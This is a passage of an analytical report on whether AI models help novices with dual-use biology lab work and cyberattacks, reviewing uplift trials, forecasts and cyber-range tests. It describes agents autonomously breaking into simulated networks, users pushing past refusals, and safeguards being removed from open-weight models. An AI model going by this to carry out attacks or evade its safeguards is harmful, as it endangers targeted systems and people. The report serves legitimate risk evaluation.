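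Heavier use of AI did not predict success either. The researchers checked this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The odds ratio was 1.39 for the amount of AI use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for the number of images uploaded (0.59 to 1.52). These intervals are too wide to rule out an effect, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Still, the result counts against the idea that participants failed simply because they didn't use the AI enough.

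A high score on a test of non-verbal reasoning was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success at growing cells. Prior experience of biology did not clearly predict it, though nobody in the trial had much. A novice's general ability may therefore matter more than a little prior experience.

### What the design left out

A real attacker would face several obstacles that the trial removed. As at Los Alamos, the organisers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to carry their own product from one stage to the next. Assembling the DNA was simpler than it would be in a real project, and the virus was harmless and is generally considered easier to make than some dangerous ones. Even the nine people who completed all three core tasks did not show that they could run a whole project alone.

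Other features of the design made success harder than it might be outside the trial. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. They could not study between sessions. An attacker could get help from a knowledgeable friend, from a stranger given a cover story, or from someone they paid, and would not have to stop after eight weeks. The time limit matters because AI seemed to speed people up. A participant who was making faster progress but ran out of time counted as a failure, and might have succeeded with another month.

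Real success rates would probably be lower for both groups because of the missing obstacles and higher because of the missing help, and we can't calculate the net effect. Nor can we infer directly from either omission whether the ratio between the groups would change. It would fall if human helpers could do whatever the AI did, and rise if AI were especially good at, for example, planning purchases or joining the stages together.

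The researchers caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them were likely to improve.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published a pilot study they had run at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The three-day task involved getting harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. There were only ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no experience of this kind of work. Five used the internet alone, and five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

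On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five who had the internet but no AI. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed all three days. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it.

The AI group did better on all of these measures, but only by one or two people. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time by chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small for statistical significance and describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

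The pilot was also unlikely to show a large effect, because most people could do the task without AI. Their success rates were much higher than in the Active Site trial. This may be partly because an expert helped them whenever they got stuck, not only before a second attempt, but the task was also shorter and probably easier. Some of the AI users complained that o1's answers were too detailed and slowed them down. A person with more experience would know what to skip.

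### What forecasters expected

While the Active Site trial was running, the nonprofit asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. The institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

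| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Each group was so small that the differences could easily be due to chance.

Most respondents expected too much of AI. The overall median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The trial's confidence interval rules out a 15-point rise, but the trial does not rule out a doubling. So we can be much more confident that forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed than that they overestimated AI's relative effect.

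The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual rate, and seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for people without their skills. But they expected AI to raise success only from 30% to 40%, a ratio of 1.33, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. Dividing one median forecast by another is crude, and the match may well be luck.

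The institute also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

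This is a modest change for a result that surprised most of them, but it makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is only one of many things that determine the risk. Parry and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The respondents thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. In an earlier survey of 46 experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic on this scale rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Active Site trial makes such a large increase harder to justify from test scores alone.

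Respondents did not expect much progress in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 result, they gave median forecasts for the AI group in a repeat of the trial of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have relied too heavily on a single trial with nine successes. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and a group that had just overestimated AI in the laboratory could easily overcorrect.

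## Did the novices fail for lack of skill or because the advice was wrong?

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND investigated why AI had helped so little in the Active Site trial. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and rebuilt their timelines from the trial's data. They started with DNA assembly, the core task in which people with AI had done slightly worse than people without it.

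Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way of joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Then they had to join the pieces in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues examined the first step because nobody who got it wrong could succeed later, and because they expected a model with enough context to get it right. Participants' choices were also fairly easy to check in the notebooks.

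### From 77 people to 12

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. The trial's researchers counted 56 of those 60 as requesting the right ones, and 12 people succeeded. On those figures, only 21% of those with the right materials could do the laboratory work, which suggests that most of them lacked the manual skill.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and the notebooks show that many of these people then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified people by what they used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

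| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 56 people originally coded as having made choices that could have worked, only 29 had done so. The other 27 would have failed even if an expert had done the laboratory work. Among the 29, 41% succeeded in the laboratory, about twice the rate under the original coding.

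The new coding changes which step looks like the bottleneck. In the original coding, 93% of the people who requested materials chose correctly, so better advice about the choice could hardly have helped. In the new coding, only 48% did (29 of 60). If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. With perfect technique, all 29 who chose correctly would have succeeded. Fixing either the choice or the technique would therefore have roughly doubled the number of successes.

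Laboratory skill may still have mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed anyway. The new figures also cover only one of the three core tasks, assembling DNA. Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks. If that number had risen in proportion to successes at assembling DNA, it would have been about eight, or 11% of the group. That is still low, but it is twice the rate that many people took as evidence that AI doesn't help beginners.

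### Why 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the laboratory step "could be as high as 41%", because nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right pieces. They might well have done worse than those who chose correctly, since choosing correctly takes care and persistence, which also help in a laboratory. In the trial as a whole, a few capable people accounted for most of the full completions.

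A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people were especially able, and that 16 of them chose correctly and 10 of those succeeded. Of the other 40, 13 chose correctly and two of those succeeded. This gives the real totals of 29 correct choices and 12 successes. If all 60 had received the right answers and each group had kept its own success rate in the laboratory, only about 19 would have succeeded. That is 31% of the 60, compared with the 41% success rate among the 29 who chose correctly.

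The 41% could also be too low. The 29 would include anyone who spent six weeks on the wrong pieces before finding the right ones, and that person would have had little time left to practise with them. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 29 is wide, from about 26% to 59%. The original figure of 21% is below that range, but the interval doesn't account for differences in ability.

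### Bad advice or bad questions?

A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't prove that a model gave wrong advice. The participant may have asked a vague question, left out DNA sequences the model needed, or ignored a correct answer. The transcripts contain plenty of incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues also found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

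This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to tell whether the model or the user was at fault for a wrong answer. An expert would have known which details to include and might have got a correct answer from the same model. If so, the novices lacked skill in questioning the model rather than hands-on skill.

Bad advice from models also can't explain why the task was hard, though it could explain why AI gave people no advantage. People in the internet group had no AI and had to make the same choices, and few of them completed the task either. Those who failed may have made similar mistakes when choosing, struggled in the laboratory, or both.

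According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes older models made. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong pieces and method, while a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. This favours the weak form of the know-how claim, in which models come to supply skills that users lack. A model that can answer a badly written question well also reduces how much users need to know about how to ask.

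But the improvement is in the models' answers, and no comparable trial has yet tested novices using the new answers in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose a step that they expected models to be good at, so we can't assume the same progress on other steps, such as judging whether cells look healthy.

The analysis weakens one argument for expecting slow progress. The forecasters who saw the trial's results predicted that only 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they did so long before the new coding came out. If about half of the people who attempted DNA assembly failed at a step that models can now do, 7% looks a little low.

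### The same generation of models on a computer

Novices did much better with AI when the whole problem could be worked on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people worked on eight sets of biology problems, with or without AI. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task, either with AI or without it.

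Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that AI had turned the novices into experts.

The fourfold gain also started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, notes that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, within the confidence interval.) Novices with AI still got about five in six of these difficult questions wrong.

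The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, even though a participant could have matched a model by pasting in the question and submitting its answer. Some novices therefore did worse because of how they used the models. They may have overruled a correct answer, trusted the weaker of two models that disagreed, or asked about only part of the problem.

The shortfall is good evidence of an elicitation problem, although its size is uncertain. Some participants had experience of writing prompts or evaluating models, so unfamiliarity with chatbots can't be the whole explanation. Lack of effort may be part of it, since most participants in the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and someone planning a crime might try harder. On one of the longer tasks, the comparison favoured the humans because the organisers gave them a relevant scientific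 paper that the models had to find, and scored any refusal by a model as zero.

AI multiplied accuracy in this study but made no difference to DNA assembly in the laboratory trial, even though half of that task was also computer work. Participants in both used models from the same companies and roughly the same period. One plausible reason for the difference is that a test question comes with everything needed to answer it, while the laboratory participants had to work out what the question was, find the relevant information and give it to the model. They also got little help from their results. When an assembly failed, a novice couldn't tell whether the pieces, the method or their own technique was to blame.

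If this is right, scores on written tests overstate how much a novice will gain from a model, even when the work needs no manual skill. The scores would predict that gain better as models get better at requesting missing information.

### Can newer models read an experiment?

Beginners most need a teacher's help in recognising that something has gone wrong and knowing what to do next. Jia and colleagues rank diagnosing unfamiliar failures as the hardest laboratory skill to learn. Several tests published in autumn 2026 measure how well AI can interpret experiments and choose the next step.

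OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, released on November 6, consists of 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss. Published figures usually come from experiments that worked, while a novice will more often be looking at the results of one that failed.

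DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article on the new tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast progress, but OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. OpenAI says the model still needs to improve at reading images, checking experimental controls and taking account of context.

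Two of the mistakes show why an average score can mislead. In one task, GPT-6 Astra missed some bacterial colonies and counted some empty spots, so its total was about 12% too high. That error would be harmless for many purposes. In another task, it saw that the samples showed two different patterns but mixed up which was which, so it picked the wrong colony. A novice who followed that advice could spend weeks working on the wrong sample.

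BioBasicsBench tests models without a human user. It gives the model the images and readings it needs, whereas a novice has to realise that a photograph would help, take a usable one and mention anything unusual about how they ran the experiment. Many participants in the 2025 trial never sent the model a picture, so its ability to read one couldn't help them.

Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for models than reading results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) set AI agents 20 tasks, each giving them the records of a real laboratory project up to a point where the scientists had made a decision and asking them to commit to the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, and a different choice isn't always worse, so the agents' decisions may be somewhat better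 than their scores suggest.

The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well, and they did better when given a one-sentence hint. Reilly and colleagues conclude from this improvement that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice could not. So on this kind of task, the same model would probably help an expert more than a novice, and a test that includes expert hints would overstate how much the model helps a novice.

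### When machines do the handling

Another way to separate judgement from manual skill is to have machines do the manual work. A group of universities and laboratories did this in AISLE, a test published two days after BioBasicsBench. They connected seven models to two automated laboratories. A model proposed an experiment, machines carried it out, and the model received the measurements and proposed the next experiment. The tasks were harmless chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour.

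DeepTech reports 4,079 real experiments, with results far below those in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on the simulated version of the optimisation tasks and 16.46 on the real one. In the hardest set of mixing tasks, none of the 54 runs met the strict standard for success.

The AISLE team also introduced a hidden fault that made the equipment start dispensing slightly wrong amounts. The model got back to its target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had been the best at finding good mixtures, did not recover in any of its three attempts. Claude repeated an old experiment, detected a change in the result and correctly attributed it to a problem with the system. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the fault, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also detected the discrepancy but attributed it to noise.

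These are errors of judgement rather than manual skill, and they resemble a human beginner's mistakes. If models make them even with precise machines and clean measurements, we should expect more when a novice with shaky technique takes the measurements. However, most of the optimisation tasks allowed only 12 rounds of experiments. With many more tries, a model can do useful work despite noisy measurements. When OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with the previous best, according to DeepTech.

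OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a more ambitious biology test by a company called Sequitur Research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of it. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once it had started.

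This test comes closer than a written one to measuring whether an AI system could replace the user's know-how, because no user takes part. But the samples and instruments are simulated, and AISLE shows that a model can do much worse when they are real. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility. Few novices have one, and in an ordinary laboratory someone would still have to do the manual work. A high score would therefore raise more concern about misuse by a well-equipped organisation than by a lone amateur. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has not yet decided what result would indicate concerning uplift.

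The latest model does not appear to have suddenly closed the gap either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable, but with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biology. The models' advice has clearly improved since mid-2025. Their judgement during an experiment has also improved but remains unreliable, and none of these tests measures what a novice would achieve with the new models' help.

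### A trial that could separate advice from hands

A repeat of the 2025 trial with newer models would show whether AI now helps, but not why. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the advice while keeping people's skill the same. They could use one harmless task with a computer stage and a laboratory stage, and randomly assign novices to three groups:

- The first group would use a mid-2025 model throughout.
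- The second would use a current model throughout.
- The third would use the mid-2025 model, but would also receive an expert-checked answer sheet for the computer stage.

The difference between the first and third groups would show how many failures came from wrong choices. The 29 people in the reanalysis may have been unusually able, but the third group would not be, because the answer sheet would be assigned at random. Those in the third group who still failed would have failed in the laboratory, through poor technique or poor advice about technique. The second group's results would show how much of the answer sheet's benefit a current model can provide, and whether the model also helps in the laboratory.

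Such a trial would have to be larger than the 2025 one, which had about 75 people per group. Suppose 16% of the first group succeeded, as in 2025. If 41% is the right figure for the laboratory step, the answer sheet would double that rate, and researchers would need about 130 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the answer sheet raised the rate only to 25%, as in the invented example with 20 especially able people, they would need about 400 per group.

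A cheaper study could answer part of the question. Researchers could give about 100 novices the right choices and see how many completed the laboratory step, which would estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points. They could also ask trained technicians to follow the advice in the 2025 transcripts without correcting it. If the technicians succeeded where the novices had failed, the novices' technique would be to blame; otherwise, the advice would be. It would be hard, though, to get skilled people to carry out an instruction they can see is wrong.

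## Can people without hacking skills attack computer systems with AI?

Hacking is done on a computer, so an AI agent can in principle do all of it. A novice in a laboratory still has to handle the samples, even with perfect advice. If AI can supply the skill that users lack, we should therefore see this in hacking first.

### Practice targets

Researchers can't let volunteers break into real companies, so they use two kinds of practice target. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the organisers build a deliberately vulnerable system and hide secret text, the "flag", inside it. Participants prove they got in by submitting that text. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning with AI agents, explains that beginners struggle with these challenges because they have to use many tools, interpret unfamiliar output and coordinate several steps. People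 usually learn to do this through experience.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The attacker starts with some access and has to move through the network to reach a goal, so a range also tests planning and recovery from mistakes.

Retries are unusually useful on both kinds of target, because success is obvious and usually nobody is watching for intruders.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

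The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of challenges that imitates an attack from start to finish. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases including a little cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use leading chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

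Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

As in the Active Site trial, this does not mean that AI had no effect. If the trial had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each group would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error would then be roughly 20 points either way on the novices' 18-point gain, and nearly 30 on the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains. AI may therefore have helped novices a great deal or hardly at all, and the trial is only weak evidence that it helps novices more than people with technical skills.

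Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also excludes everyone who failed. If some weaker novices could finish only with AI, and did so slowly, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and make the benefit look smaller than it is.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

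When every step of an attack has to work, it matters a lot whether AI helps with one step or all of them. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps, which gives about a 6% chance of completing them all. If AI raises only the first step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 11%. If it raises all four steps to 70%, the overall chance is 24%.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* also found that AI agents made it easier for novices to get started by giving them a structured introduction to the work. Part of this benefit may be specific to volunteers, who may need more encouragement to continue than criminals who expect to make money. Still, an easier start may lead more people to attempt attacks, even if each attacker remains unlikely to succeed.

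Half of the AI users also encountered refusals, and about one in five (roughly 16 people) had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues say that this made participants less efficient, so the trial probably understates how much the same models without safeguards could have helped novices.

The models had limits too. In spring 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in two of the hardest capture-the-flag competitions, and it solved none of the challenges. In an easier contest that June, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Claude's users in these contests weren't novices, so a lack of skill on their part can't explain why it didn't solve more.

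Models of that period also depended on direction. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a test of three models, including two from RAND's trial, on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. The models generally did very well when the testers directed them to a specific task and less well without that direction. Novices, unlike experts, usually couldn't provide it. In 2025, then, the models' capability and the users' know-how probably both limited what novices could do.

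### RAND's re-test with agents

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The agent's prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, yet it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

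Unskilled attackers used to depend on skilled programmers to write their malicious code. Sperisen and colleagues point out that an agent can now write and run such code on demand. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

However, no novices took part in the re-test. The researchers ran the agents, and they would have known that each challenge had a solution and recognised when a process was stuck. A real novice might give up or interfere. In the computer-based biology study, novices often did worse than the models they were using. That gap should be smaller here, because a user who only has to state a goal and wait has fewer chances to make the result worse.

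In one case, a model found and exploited the progress a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that don't fully clean up after an attack. It also means that at least one of the successes was helped by earlier work.

Even so, the re-test is strong evidence against the strong form of the know-how claim for this kind of task.

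### Was it the model or the software?

Two things had changed since the trial. The models were newer, and they were running inside software that let them act instead of only giving advice. RAND tested two of the four possible combinations on these challenges:

| | Models of 2025 | Models of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | People almost never finished the harder chains | Not tested |
| Agent software | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

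The two results therefore can't show whether capability or packaging made the difference. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to a 2025 or 2026 model, in either a chat window or agent software, and give them all the same challenges and the same amount of time. If novices succeeded with the 2025 model in agent software, packaging would be the main cause. If they succeeded only with the 2026 model, even in a chat window, capability would be the main cause. Novices might also need both, because good agent software helps little if the model keeps making mistakes.

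Such a trial would need only about 20 people per group, far fewer than the laboratory trials require, to have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 50%. Researchers could answer half of the question without any participants by running the 2025 models in Claude Code with RAND's prompts.

If better software can make an existing model much more dangerous, a developer's safety tests can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

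Tests that change the model but keep the software the same provide some indirect evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates models' "time horizons", the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI runs every model in the same simple agent software, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In this setup, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

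In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons, the length of the tasks models can manage, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. The newest models in RAND's trial came out six months before Opus 4.6. At 4.7 months per doubling, time horizons would have become about 2.4 times as long over those six months. So capability rose quickly while the packaging stayed the same.

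These estimates are rough. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for how long the rest take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those. Because the tests limit tokens, the estimates also understate what models can do with more tokens.

A 2.4-fold increase could be enough to turn near-total failure into complete success, because small gains can compound over many steps. If the chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing ten in a row rises from 0.1% to 11%.

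The software built around a model also affects how well it performs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models running in basic agent software with the best agents that outside developers had built around models. On a software engineering test in late 2024, the outside developers' software raised the average success rate by almost 40%, although the advantage has since shrunk. Both sides of this comparison were agents, so moving from a chat window to an agent could make a bigger difference.

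### A competition between human and AI teams

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The contest provides partial evidence on one of the missing combinations, agent software with 2025 models. Teams registered as either human-only teams or AI teams, which used agents under human supervision. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

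Overall, 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human teams. But on average, only 43% of AI teams solved each "very easy" challenge, and 20% solved each "easy" one. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, and three were not solved by any AI team, while the best human team solved all 36. Using an agent therefore did not guarantee success in 2025, which suggests that better models contributed to the results of RAND's re-test. This is only weak evidence, however, because the challenges were different from RAND's.

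The company also compared teams by their final ranking:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate divided by human teams' | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite AI teams finished challenges about four times as fast as elite human teams, while lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones. Hack The Box linked the slowness to weak supervision and unfamiliarity with the tools, which left agents stuck in unproductive loops. This suggests that users need know-how to benefit from agents.

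But the solve rates suggest that AI helped weaker teams more, since the AI teams' advantage was largest when the comparison included weaker teams and shrank towards the top of the rankings. Slower times don't necessarily mean that AI held weak teams back. If an agent helps a team solve a challenge that it would otherwise have abandoned, but the solution takes a long time, the team's average time gets worse even though it has solved more challenges.

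None of these figures reliably measures the effect of AI, because the teams chose whether to use it and which tools to use. Connecting an agent to the competition took some technical ability, so the AI teams may already have been more capable. The rankings are also a poor measure of experience, because a skilled team whose agent failed would count as weak and a less skilled team with an excellent agent would count as elite. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI results come from only about six teams.

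The figure of 3.2 is also less impressive than it seems because Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that very few human teams solved can raise the average a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

### From single challenges to whole networks

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

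The Last Ones is weakly defended and has a route through it that the designers planted. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

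| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A skilled operator would otherwise do this work, so on this task the models supplied the technical know-how as well as the knowledge. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

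Several conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to signs of an attack. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. One standard security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

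The absence of defenders may matter most, because the attacks took so long. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's about 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a faster model is a problem for defenders even if it succeeds no more often.

In other ways, real networks may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to make mistakes and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations have. AISI also thinks that a bigger budget, better agent software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

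A novice could have typed the objective, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI's staff set up the agent and placed it on a machine with access to the network. A real attacker would have to arrange this, choose a target and use whatever the attack obtained. We would need evidence from outside the laboratory to know whether criminals manage all that with AI.

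An attacker using the public version would also have to deal with its safeguards, which have become stricter. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that seek prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with RAND's, which count people who met a refusal. But a novice who could get past the refusals of 2025 with a few follow-ups might find it harder now.

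The models still fail at some hacking tasks. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the most difficult category. Model capability still limits what any user can do with AI against targets like those.

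### Models without enforceable safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Its developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore partly determines how long safeguards can keep a capability from novices.

That gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges in April. GLM-5.2 might not solve all of those challenges, but it could probably solve many of them.

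Cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that a long run on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. These prices are for using the models over the internet. Someone who wanted to avoid all monitoring would need to host the model on suitable hardware, which takes money and some technical skill.

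Open-weight models are further behind on long attacks. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on The Last Ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model.

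If the lag of four to seven months continued, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) between March and June 2027. This extrapolation is crude, and AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. Kimi K3's results suggest that open-weight models had not done so by July.

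Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the best closed models' remaining lead less to basic cybersecurity knowledge than to reliability. They are better at keeping a long operation on course, adapting after setbacks and turning partial progress into a result. AISI is more cautious about the cause, since a model that stalls halfway through a cyber range may have lost track of its plan or may be unable to do the next step. If Irregular is right, an experienced hacker could make up for much of what an open-weight model lacks by noticing when it has gone wrong and redirecting it, which a novice could not do. These models therefore probably still help skilled people more on long attacks.

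## Have criminals gained much from AI so far?

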